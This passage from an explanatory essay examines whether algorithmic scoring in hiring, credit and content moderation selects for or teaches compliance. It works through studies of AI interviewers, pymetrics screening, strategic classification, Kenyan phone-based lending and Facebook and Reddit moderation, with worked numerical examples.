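Managers' ratings can have an even stronger effect. Suppose a call centre has 200 past recruits who all handle the same number of calls, but half do as they are told and half argue. Supervisors rate 60% of the obedient recruits as good workers, but only 40% of the argumentative ones. A model that could tell the two groups apart from test answers would give obedient applicants a 60% chance of a good rating and argumentative ones a 40% chance. If the employer advances only people who score above 50%, it will reject every argumentative applicant, even though supervisors rated 40% of the argumentative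 recruits as good workers. Real tests measure such traits much less accurately, which would soften the effect, but pymetrics does use a 50% cut-off when it publishes results.

### What supervisors rewarded before software

Human managers may already favor compliant people. In *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976), the economists Bowles and Gintis argued that schools prepare children for work mainly by getting them used to hierarchy, and that teachers and bosses reward the same traits. For the claim about bosses, they relied on research by their colleague Richard Edwards.

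Edwards (1976), in *Individual Traits and Organizational Incentives*, studied 240 workers in government offices in the Boston area. Co-workers rated one another on sixteen pairs of personality traits, and Edwards compared these ratings with supervisors' ratings of the workers. Three traits predicted a good rating from the supervisor, even after Edwards controlled for age, sex, class background, education and IQ: following rules, being dependable, and adopting the organization's goals as one's own. Following rules mattered relatively more in the lowest jobs, dependability in the middle, and sharing the organization's goals at the top.

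Only the first of these traits, following rules, is close to compliance. A worker can be dependable without being obedient, and someone who shares the organization's goals rarely has to act against their will. But the jobs that employers now fill with automated tests are often low in the hierarchy, where Edwards found that following rules counted most.

Peter Meyer repeated the exercise with 237 final-year pupils at one high school in New York State. Among pupils with similar test scores, those whose classmates considered them creative, independent or aggressive got lower grades. Bowles and Gintis grouped several traits associated with good grades as "submission to authority". The label is slanted, since the group includes punctuality, persistence and dependability, which self-employed people also need. But it also counts independence and creativity against a pupil, and these are harder to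 explain as bad work habits.

Olneck and Bills (1979), in *What Makes Sammy Run?*, tested the theory on about 400 men from Kalamazoo, Michigan, whose teachers had rated their characters at about the age of 15 or 16. The men were 35 to 59 when surveyed in 1973 and 1974. Boys rated as cooperative had received better marks in English, but being cooperative did not help them later. Among the sons of white-collar workers, the cooperative ones started in lower-status jobs. Men rated above average for "executive ability" earned about 15% more than men rated below average who had the same test scores, schooling and job status.

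Both findings could be true. Supervisors may give good ratings to people who follow rules while employers promote or pay more to people who lead. Olneck and Bills had no supervisors' ratings, and teachers' opinions of the men as teenagers are a poor guide to how they behaved at work decades later. Edwards could not show that good ratings led to good careers. If both findings are right, software trained on supervisors' ratings would also favor rule-followers, while software trained on promotions or pay might not.

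Bowles and Gintis later moved away from obedience as the main explanation. In *Incentive-Enhancing Preferences*, Bowles, Gintis and Osborne (2001) argued that pay partly reflects traits that let an employer get effort at lower cost. One trait they found to matter was efficacy, roughly the sense that one's own actions make a difference. People with high efficacy may work hard without supervision, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to put up with bad treatment.

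### Tests that pick people who stay

Testing changes whom employers hire. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker stayed 99 days, and one in six left after a month. A vendor supplied an online questionnaire on technical skills, personality, reasoning and fit for the job. The vendor had compared past applicants' answers with their later performance to find which questions best predicted success, and it advertised the test as a way to reduce turnover. The test scored applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule the score.

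The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it while allowing for differences between locations and changes over time. Recruits stayed about 15% longer where managers had the test scores, according to the recruitment trade publication ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*. Among recruits who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

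But among the workers whose output per hour Hoffman and colleagues could see, about a quarter of the total, output was much the same for all three colours. The test seems to have found people who stayed longer but didn't produce more, which may mean it selected for patience with a dull job. The similar output could also be a side effect of managers' choices. A manager who hired a red applicant presumably saw something else to like, so red recruits would be better than red applicants in general, and a real difference in productivity between the colours might not show up among the people hired.

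Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with recruits who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that many of these managers were biased or mistaken. They found no sign that the managers had accepted shorter stays in return for higher output. However, they could not see job offers, so a manager whose top-rated applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. They also did not measure whether the managers' own choices were more or less compliant than the test's.

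### AI interviewers

Jabarian and Henkel tested what happens when AI conducts job interviews but people still decide whom to hire. PSG received 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned most eligible applicants to a human recruiter or an AI voice agent, and let the rest choose between them. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with the results of a language and analytical skills test, and made the hiring decisions.

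The table compares the 13,557 applications assigned to a human interviewer with the 40,103 assigned to the AI. The last row can be calculated from the numbers of people who started and stayed.

| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
| Still employed after a month, among those who started | 82.0% | 81.9% |

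The AI group did better on the first three measures, by 12%, 18% and 17%. PSG's recruiters had mostly expected it to do the same or worse. Retention rose because more people in the AI group received offers and turned up for work, but those who started were no more likely to last a month (last row). In each group, about 59% of those who left did so by choice and the rest were dismissed. The 2026 version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), adds that the productivity of the workers hired did not decline.

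There is no sign here that AI interviews selected people less ready to quit, though a month is a short time in which to detect a difference. In the transcripts of interviews with human recruiters, applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer. If these questions were mostly about pay and shifts, recruiters may have been marking down people who wanted to know what they were agreeing to. But many may have been requests to repeat or explain something. Applicants asked the AI fewer questions, and Jabarian and Henkel suggest that its consistent prompting left less need for clarification. Sorting the questions by type would show which explanation is right.

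### A better match, or a weaker readiness to quit?

As with the delivery drivers at TForce, long service may mean that the job suits the worker or that the worker finds it hard to leave. A simple rule covers both possibilities. A worker stays as long as

V + R > A

- V is what the present job is worth to the worker, in dollars an hour, counting both the pay and how much they like the work.
- A is what the best available alternative is worth to them.
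- R is the worker's reluctance to move, which is how much better than V the alternative would have to be before they left.

Two workers each earn $15 an hour. One enjoys the job enough to value it at $18 an hour and isn't reluctant to move, so V is 18 and R is 0. The other values it only for the pay but would need an extra $3 an hour to accept the disruption of changing jobs, so V is 15 and R is 3. If a rival offers each of them a job worth $17 an hour, both will stay. Their employer's records will look the same, and a hiring model trained on them will count both as successes. But the first worker is $1 an hour better off for staying, and the second is $2 an hour worse off.

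People may stay in a job for reasons other than docility. Someone with no savings may be unable to go two weeks without pay, and someone else may fear losing health insurance. A hiring model trained on length of service could therefore favour people with few alternatives as well as compliant people, and the employer would not know which it was getting.

Records of output and of why people left would help a little. If high scorers stay longer because the firm dismisses fewer of them, they are probably better at the job. If they stay longer because fewer of them quit, the job may suit them or they may be reluctant to move. To tell which, researchers would need to ask recruits, soon after they start and again later, how much they like the job and what other jobs they could get. Tax or payroll records could show what similar people earned after leaving. If the job suits high scorers, they should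 like it more than low scorers do and rarely pass up better work. If they are reluctant to move, they should like it no more than others do and pass up better work more often.

An experiment could go further by offering a randomly chosen group of workers a month's pay to change jobs. In the example, this could persuade the second worker to leave if money was holding them back, while the first would stay. A worker who still turned down the better job would more likely be staying out of habit or deference.

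### Applicants who perform for the machine

Applicants also try to work out what the software is looking for. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) compared how people present themselves when they believe an AI, rather than a person, will assess them. The research covered twelve studies and over 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025). People facing AI presented themselves as more analytical because they believed AI particularly valued this. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) reports that they also played down empathy, creativity and intuition, and suggests that candidates may end up looking more alike.

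People described themselves as more analytical to suit a preference they only assumed the software had. That adjustment resembles compliance, although being analytical isn't the same as being compliant. The freelancers who charged too little to satisfy a hidden rating system did something similar. But an applicant only has to keep it up for the length of the application, and nothing in the experiments suggests that anyone became more analytical afterwards.

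Some applicants are open about performing. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collected 167 Reddit comments, most of them about how to get through AI interviews. People recommended memorizing answers to common questions, and some used chatbots to write their answers or AI voices to deliver them. One commenter described the interviews as "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases".

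A screen for compliance works less well when some applicants fake it. Suppose half of a firm's applicants will do as they are told at work and half will not, and a test rejects everyone whose answers sound independent. If nobody pretends, everyone who passes will be compliant. If 60% of the independent applicants give the answers the employer wants, 80 of every 100 applicants pass, and only 50 of those 80, or 62.5%, are compliant. If 90% do, the figure falls to 52.6%, barely above the 50% the firm would get by hiring at random. The employer may not notice, since people who can act compliant in an interview may also do so at work.

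Some hiring tests are harder to fake than others. Bommasani and colleagues think applicants would find it difficult to manipulate pymetrics' games the way they can manipulate a personality questionnaire. The company also keeps each person's results for 330 days, so applicants can't practise on one employer and do better with the next. But a game that people can't fake may still not measure anything useful, and Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the scores predicted good work. *Better Together* (2025) cites research in which software scored video interviews about as reliably as human raters did, but software can also give consistent scores to applicants who are acting.

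Language models make it easier for applicants to act the part. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes experiments on CVs that contained unsupported claims. Instructions to the model and human checks both reduced these claims, but neither removed every subtle error. A language model that ranks CVs might also favour text written in its own style, and so reward applicants for their choice of writing tool, which is weak evidence of their character.

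Other applicants refuse to take part. *Better Together* describes an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States, some of whom had to record an interview for AI to evaluate. This requirement cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. But in the Philippines, only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 78% of applicants who were given a choice picked the AI.

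The two experiments differ in country, occupation and type of interview, so the gap could have several causes. Well-qualified applicants probably have other employers to try, which makes it easier for them to walk away. If so, an AI interview can filter out people who are unwilling to put up with it before it scores anyone. That would be selection for compliance in a narrow sense, though the people who stay may also need the job more.

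### When many employers use the same screen

Someone rejected by one employer can normally apply to another. Suppose each of five employers rejects half its applicants. If their screens are independent, an applicant's chance of failing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same screen and the same information about the applicant, anyone who fails once fails every time, so the chance is 50%.

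Employers often share hiring systems because few can afford to build their own, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) called it outcome homogenization when the same people get the same bad result from different decision-makers, and predicted that this would become more common as systems shared more components.

Bommasani and colleagues looked for applicants who were rejected for every position they applied to, using 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended against 41.8% of applications, which in practice usually meant rejection. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each screen had rejected people independently at the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received none, compared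 with fewer than 2 in 10,000 if the screens were independent. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but the researchers allowed for that and still found more blanket rejection than chance would produce.

The software may not have caused all of this excess. Five human recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. To check, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Those applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as chance predicts. But the researchers had made the applications about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every firm to reject. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants through employers that don't share a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no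 independent measure of applicants' quality.

They also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models and found that 52 of the models recommended even the least successful applicant. But people don't apply for hundreds of jobs. In a simulation where applicants tried a realistic range of positions, they had to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the screens had been independent.

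*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether more people end up without work when firms use the same screening system. Once the top-ranked candidates have taken jobs, firms that still have openings must hire from those who remain. If five firms have ten jobs each and 100 people apply, 50 will get jobs whether the firms use one ranking or five, but which people get them will change.

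The more important effect for compliance is that firms sharing one hiring model tend to reject the same people. Suppose that one manager in four doesn't mind staff who argue. An argumentative person who applies to five firms has a 76% chance of meeting at least one such manager (1 − 0.75⁵). If all five firms instead use one shared model with a one-in-four chance of being tolerant, the chance falls to 25%, and applying to more firms that use the model won't raise it. The firms hire as many people as before, but argumentative people are more likely to be among those not hired. pymetrics usually trained separate models for its clients, which preserves some variety, although Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models in use at more than one company.

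One employer's preference for compliant staff could be hard to find because it could be hidden in a vendor's overall average. Racial disparities at the vendor pymetrics were hidden this way. Under the usual US guideline, regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate falls below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. No racial group fell below that line across all pymetrics positions together, but when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below it for Black applicants.

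An employer could use such a model to avoid likely union supporters without asking anyone about unions, for example by basing it only on employees from sites where staff had voted against a union. None of these hiring studies recorded applicants' views on unions, so they provide no evidence that any employer has done this. Researchers with access to a vendor's models could check by giving union members and otherwise similar non-members the same assessment and comparing their scores for each position.

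## Does credit scoring change habits, or only the behaviour that is scored?

Borrowers have credit scores for decades, and lenders usually report their payments every month, whereas job applicants only have to score well with hiring software until the employer decides. If scoring can make people keep up habits they first adopted for the score, credit scoring should do so.

Lenders are the main users of credit scores in the United States, but many landlords check them too, and insurers in most states use a version of them. With an applicant's permission, employers may see the credit report but not the score.

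Being solvent isn't enough to earn a good score, since FICO ignores savings and doesn't score people who have never borrowed. Borrowers' scores also depend on how much of their credit limit they use. If someone owes $1,000 on a card with a $2,000 limit and the bank raises the limit to $5,000, the share they use falls from 50% to 20% and their score will probably rise, although they owe the same amount. Many borrowers learn to raise their scores with tricks like this.

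Refusing to pay can also look like being unable to pay. A customer who withholds payment for a botched repair may end up with a debt in collection, just like someone who has run out of money.

### Adjusting to a known rule

Computer scientists call the problem of people adjusting to a scoring rule strategic classification. In the version that Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2015), a decision-maker announces a rule and people then change what it measures if the gain is worth the cost. Each person shows the behaviour y that gives the largest value of

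f(y) − c(x, y)

- x is how the person would behave if nobody were scoring them.
- y is the behaviour they show.
- f(y) is the value to them of the decision that y earns.
- c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y.

The decision-maker wants to make the same decision it would have made if people hadn't changed their scores. Suppose a loan is worth $400 to each applicant and raising a score costs $10 a point, so people will raise theirs by up to 40 points to get it. A lender that wants borrowers with a natural score of 600 or more should then set the cutoff at 640. Anyone at 600 or above can reach it for $400 or less, while anyone below 600 would have to spend more than the loan is worth.

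The lender now approves exactly the people it wanted, but those with natural scores from 600 to 639 each have to spend up to $400 to get a loan they already deserved. They have to do this only because others might cheat.

This theory assumes that changing the scored behaviour does not make someone a better borrower. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) make the same assumption in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, but note that it would not fit a student who "games" an exam by studying. Much of the disagreement about credit scoring is over whether paying on time to raise a score is more like studying or cheating.

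### When the lender keeps updating the rule

Lenders also update their models using data on people who have already adjusted to the previous model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues study this loop in general, for any model that changes what it predicts. Each round of retraining follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θₜ)

- θₜ is the model in use in round t.
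- D(θₜ) is the data that people produce while that model is in use.

The loop settles if it reaches a model that is the best fit to the behaviour it produces.

A lender that approves everyone with an above-average score gives a simple example. Each year it resets the cutoff to the average score of that year's applicants. Without any cutoff, applicants would average 600. A cutoff of 500 is so easy to pass that nobody adjusts, but for each point above 500, applicants raise their scores by r points. So

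next cutoff = 600 + r × (current cutoff − 500)

Starting from a cutoff of 600, the result depends on r:

| r | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 600 | 620 | 624 | 624.8 | Settles at 625 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 650 | 675 | 687.5 | Settles at 700 |
| 1 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | Rises by 100 every year |

The cutoff settles if r is below 1 and otherwise keeps rising. This is a special case of a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates as a guarantee that the loop settles if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how strongly behaviour responds to the model, γ is how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best fit, and β is how quickly the slope of the error can change. In the example γ and β are both 1 and ε is r. Some loops settle even when the condition does not hold.

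Keeping the cutoff secret could raise r, because applicants may aim well above their guess, as some freelancers did with hidden ratings. If most people overshoot, the average will always be above the cutoff, so the lender will keep raising it. Real scores have a maximum (850 for the standard FICO score), so the lender would eventually have to judge applicants on something else.

Even a loop that settles can waste applicants' effort. When r is 0.5, the average applicant's score rises by 100 points, and the lender still rejects about half of applicants. Björkegren and colleagues point out that the lender's predictions don't suffer if everyone adjusts equally. A lender that cares only about accuracy may therefore not notice the wasted effort. But if the extra points come from real prudence, fewer people will default and the lender could afford to approve more applicants.

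Even when retraining settles on a model, that model may not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which it is the worst one available, once people's responses to it are counted. This can happen because each retraining finds the model that best fits present behaviour, without accounting for how people will react to the new model. A lender could try to account for those reactions in advance, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding even a locally best rule for strategic classification is computationally hard in general.

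### Paying Kenyans to use their phones like rich people

Many lending apps in Kenya score people who have no borrowing record by how they use their phones. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from such an app around the time of the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren et al., 2025). The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid participants according to its predictions about them.

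In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did. In others the app paid them for one kind of behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Comparing the two showed how easily people could change each behaviour. The number of texts they sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. Gaming the app was twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

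In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified the participant as having a certain trait, such as a high income. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, so the formula paid more for both. Some participants knew only the trait, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out their payment.

People who didn't know the formula tried to score well but mostly guessed wrong. Across all the rules tested, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded. With the formula, 75.4% did, though many of the individual estimates were imprecise.

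Sending fewer texts does not raise anyone's income, so these participants changed only the behaviour that was scored. Because of such changes, disclosing the formula of an ordinary model raised its prediction error by 23%. Björkegren and colleagues also built a model that allowed for how people would respond, mainly by giving less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. With that formula disclosed, the error was only 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary model kept secret.

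That result implies that a lender that only wants to predict does best with a rule that changes people's behaviour little, whereas a delivery platform that rewards acceptance wants couriers to accept more jobs. But lenders also gain when borrowers pay on time, so they have no reason to discourage that.

Retraining didn't solve the problem in the researchers' simulations. In one, the lender was still switching after 1,000 rounds between rules that gave a behaviour a lot of weight and rules that gave it little. Borrowers who followed those rules would have to reverse their behaviour with each switch, which seems unlikely to form a habit. In another, based on the Kenyan data, retraining did about as well as the researchers' own model after four rounds and then got worse.

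The experiment provides little evidence about whether changes in behaviour last. The researchers assume in their model that people return to their natural behaviour when payment stops, and they use the unpaid weeks to measure that behaviour. But their data could help to test this assumption. According to the paper's later online appendix (Björkegren and colleagues, 2026), about a third of the participants were in an unpaid week at any given time during the stage that paid for single behaviours. If people who had just been paid to send texts still sent more than others in the following unpaid week, some of the payment's effect would have lasted at least a week.

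People who borrow from real lending apps have a stronger reason to change. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania that Björkegren and colleagues cite, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile accounts. These people are saving partly to look creditworthy, but the money could still help them in an emergency. By contrast, a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules took $30,000 in a day.

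### Seeing the score

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2018), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 people who had student loans from the American lender Sallie Mae. The researchers messaged a randomly chosen group to let them know they could view their FICO score. A year later, they were less likely than the others to have an overdue payment, and their scores were higher.

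They were also more likely to have at least one revolving credit account, such as a credit card. Paying on time is prudent by almost anyone's standard and saves people late fees. Homonoff and colleagues report in the 2021 version that one in five consumer credit accounts incurs such fees each quarter. Having a credit card is harder to judge. Some people may have opened one because they needed it, and others because FICO treats someone without cards as a higher risk. The score would have led the second group to take on a lender's product to show that they could be trusted with it.

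The effects lasted at least a year, longer than those of a reminder usually would. But lenders kept using the scores throughout, so the experiment can't separate adaptation from lasting change. Lenders also scored both groups, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about a score, not of being scored.

### What happens when lenders forget

Some countries require credit bureaus to delete old records. This comes closer to testing whether habits last once scoring stops, but it removes only one penalty, and lenders continue to score everything else.

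American credit bureaus remove a bankruptcy from a person's report after seven or ten years, depending on the type. In work published in 2004, the economist David Musto studied removals after ten years. People's scores jumped, and they soon had more bank cards with higher limits. Later their scores fell, and they missed more payments than their scores before the removal had predicted.

Later research, summarised by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found a smaller jump. Scores rose by 10 points in the quarter when the bankruptcy record disappeared, then fell back. Credit card borrowing rose steadily over the next three years, but the removal had no significant effect on employment or earnings. *Do Credit Markets Watch the Waving Flag of Bankruptcy?* (2017), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compared people whose bankruptcy no longer appeared with people of the same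 age and score who had never filed. The former bankrupts were much more likely to fall behind on their credit cards.

Years of expensive credit evidently hadn't made the former bankrupts as reliable as their new scores suggested, but they might still have learned something. Suppose that 20% of them would have missed payments in the year after filing, and that ten years later 12% would, compared with 8% of people with the same score who never filed. The former bankrupts would have improved a lot and still done worse than people who never filed. Higher limits could also cause missed payments by allowing people to owe more. To find out whether the years under a bad record changed anyone, researchers would need to compare former bankrupts with similar people whose records disappeared sooner, under the same credit limits.

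Another deletion suggests that people with bad records had been borrowing less because lenders wouldn't lend them more. In 2017 the American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies, such as court judgments over unpaid debts. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, removing a record raised people's credit card limits by 6% and their card debt by 6%. If a bad record had taught them to borrow less, they should have left much of the new credit unused. The extra debt isn't proof of imprudence, though, because they may have had good uses for the money.

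Lenders sort borrowers when they reject risky ones. In Chile, the deletion of default records partly reversed this sorting, because lenders could no longer easily tell past defaulters from similar people who had always paid. In the earlier example of two groups of borrowers, deleting the records would put both groups back on the same interest rate, so the reliable group would pay more and the other group less.

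The Chilean results were in the same direction. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, found that people who looked riskier after the deletion borrowed 6.4% less, while those who looked safer borrowed 11.8% more. Overall borrowing fell by 3.5%. Apparent risk rose most for poorer people with short borrowing histories who had never defaulted. Seth Zimmerman, one of the researchers, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that such policies often hurt the people they are meant to help.

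A good credit record was worth something to people who had little else to show a lender, which is a strong argument for scoring. But it doesn't settle whether the score caused their good habits. They may have paid on time because they were careful people, and the record only let lenders see that.

### Prudence or the appearance of it

The student loan borrowers could support the view that scoring teaches prudence. Paying on time is a skill people can practise, for example by setting up automatic payments, which may continue for years after they stop thinking about the score.

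A critic would say that borrowers learn which payments the score measures and neglect the rest. Suppose a household has $900 to pay $1,000 of bills. It pays the credit card in full and underpays its electricity company or a relative by $100, because neither reports to the credit bureaus. Its score stays high, although it is no more solvent than a household that paid the relative and missed the card payment. It has also learned to put lenders ahead of family. If its members come to see the score as a judgment of their character, as Fourcade and Healy expect, they may feel proud of that choice.

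Bills that don't affect a score could help to decide between these readings. If scoring teaches people to be prudent, those who start following their score should also pay more of their rent and electricity bills on time and save more. If it teaches them only to look prudent, only their scored payments should improve, and the others may get worse. Homonoff and colleagues' design would suit this test if researchers could add records from landlords and utility companies. A better test would follow people who stop borrowing, since the score no longer matters much for them.

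Scoring more kinds of data makes it harder to test whether credit scoring changes habits. If credit bureaus and apps start to count rent, phone bills and savings, people will have a reason to manage those well too, which could spread good habits. But researchers would then have fewer areas of life in which to see how people behave when it doesn't affect their score.

### China's social credit arrangements

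China's social credit system is a collection of schemes that began mostly after a 2014 government plan, and much of it deals with companies' compliance with regulations. The state doesn't give every citizen a single national score, though people often describe the system that way. Courts publish a list of people who have failed to carry out a judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford, and people on the list can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Separately, the central bank keeps ordinary credit records.

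Some Chinese cities have tried point systems. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started adult residents with 1,000 points, added points for things like volunteering, and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. Sesame Credit, a commercial score from the company behind Alipay, is voluntary and can let users hire things without a deposit. In late 2020 the central government told local authorities to record and punish only conduct covered by law or national policy.

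These schemes require different kinds of compliance. The court list penalizes people who fail to follow a judge's order, which is closer to unreliability than to independence of mind, although losing access to trains is a harsh penalty. Points for volunteering are more likely to change only the scored behaviour, because people can volunteer for the points and stop when the points stop.

The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users in 2018 and found that about 80% approved of social credit systems. Approval was higher among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who may expect to score well, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticize a government policy. Approval also doesn't show that people obey the system, since they can approve because they expect it to restrain others. In later work with Lukas Antoine, Kostka found that many participants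 said they had changed their behaviour, but self-reports can't show whether they did or whether the changes would last. A better test would be to compare volunteering and traffic offences before and after cities dropped or cut back their points schemes with the same figures in cities that kept theirs.

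## Does automated moderation produce rule-keeping, silence or departure?

Moderation software can delete a comment seconds after someone posts it and send them a warning, whereas a missed payment can take a month to affect a credit score. This speed gives people a chance to learn quickly from moderation. They may learn to follow the rules, but they may also learn to say less, disguise what they say, or say it on another site. Any of these responses would improve the platform's own moderation figures.

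### From a score to a suspension

Moderation software typically scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and acts when the score passes a threshold. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) describes how Facebook handled comments that threatened or incited violence. Above one threshold, the software hid the comment unless readers chose to show all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Commenters who had recently broken the rules also could not post for a day. As described earlier, further strikes bring longer bans and eventually the loss of the account.

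The scores contain errors, partly because classifiers handle context and dialect poorly. Permitted posts just below the deletion threshold are the most likely to be wrongly deleted, because a small error is enough to push them over it. Suppose the software deletes every post that scores above 80 out of 100, and its scores are typically off by 5 points in either direction (the standard deviation). It will wrongly delete about 16% of posts whose correct score is 75 and about 2% of those whose correct score is 70.

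A sensible user will publish a permitted post only if

v > p × C

- v is what publishing the post is worth to the user.
- p is the chance that the software wrongly deletes it.
- C is what a deletion and the strike that comes with it would cost the user.

If a strike hurts a user 20 times as much as a post benefits them, they should hold back any post with more than a 5% chance of deletion, which means any post scoring above about 72. If the typical error is 10 points instead of 5, that limit falls to about 64, and the user will hold back posts between 64 and 80 even though they are allowed. The margin widens with each strike, because the next one brings a heavier penalty.

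People with throwaway accounts lose almost nothing by being caught, so they may post things that deserve a 90 and hope the software misses them. Errors therefore do most to silence people with a lot to lose, such as a shopkeeper whose customers come through Facebook, and these may not be the people the rule was meant for. Users who hear about mistakes will also raise their estimate of p. Meta employees have warned of errors and mass account removals as AI replaces human moderators, according to *Meta*, a HuffPost Greece report (Ζώταλη, 2026).

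### What people do after a deletion

Researchers can't easily run an experiment on deletion, because it would mean leaving threats online for a random group of users. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead compared Facebook comments that scored just above a threshold with comments that scored just below it. The two kinds are nearly alike, but the software treats them differently. It did not delete every comment above the line, and Facebook deleted some below it for other reasons, such as user reports. The researchers allowed for this with a simple ratio:

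Effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

For example, if the chance of deletion rises by 50 percentage points at the threshold and later violations fall by 0.06 per person, each deletion prevents 0.12 violations on average.

The data covered 412 million comments by adults in the United States between June and August 2022. The table gives the estimated cumulative effect of a deletion on people with no recent violations.

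| Days since deletion | Change in comments that Facebook hid or deleted | Change in comments and posts written |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) |

People just below the threshold wrote an average of 13 comments each in the first week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per person. Relative to those averages, a deletion cut later violations by about half and commenting by about a third. By the fourth week people seemed to be commenting nearly as much as before, but their total violations were still lower. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking rules but not from commenting.

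This is the best evidence that automated moderation produces rule-keeping, but it's weaker on whether the change lasts. The totals are cumulative, and about 60% of the four-week fall in violations came in the first week. The effect may have been wearing off, although the four estimates come from different sets of users and are imprecise. The study also counts only violations that Facebook detected, so someone who learned to evade the software would appear to be following the rules.

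Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author. Platforms usually don't tell users that their posts are hidden, so users have nothing to learn from. That suggests people adapt to penalties they notice.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines whether removing comments improves anything besides rule-keeping on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Volunteers remove comments there by hand, so the study tests removal without automation.

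People's rule-breaking tends to build up before a removal, so it might fall afterwards even if moderators did nothing. To separate any such fall from the effect of the removal, Srinivasan and colleagues used the delay between a bad comment and its removal, often several hours. They compared people who commented during that delay and again after the removal with people whose removal came slightly later. Removal made the next comment less likely to break the rules. It did not measurably reduce swearing or make people more persuasive, although a before-and-after comparison had suggested both. People whose comments moderators removed were also somewhat more likely to leave the forum than other members, so the forum probably improved partly because rule-breakers left.

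Automated moderation may silence people less than human moderation does. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removal notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They estimated the probability that each user then went quiet, kept breaking rules, or did neither, which they call compliance. After notices from bots, the average probability of compliance was 4.5 percentage points higher than after notices from individual moderators and 7.8 points higher than after notices from shared moderator accounts. The probability of going quiet was 7 to 9 points lower. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally.

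The comparison is observational, and bots deal with different problems. More than half of their notices concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of karma, the points Reddit users earn when others like their posts. Waiting a few weeks often solves these problems, so the notices give people little reason to be afraid. Still, the bots' advantage held for every kind of violation and was larger for serious ones. However, "compliance" here includes anyone who kept posting and wasn't caught again.

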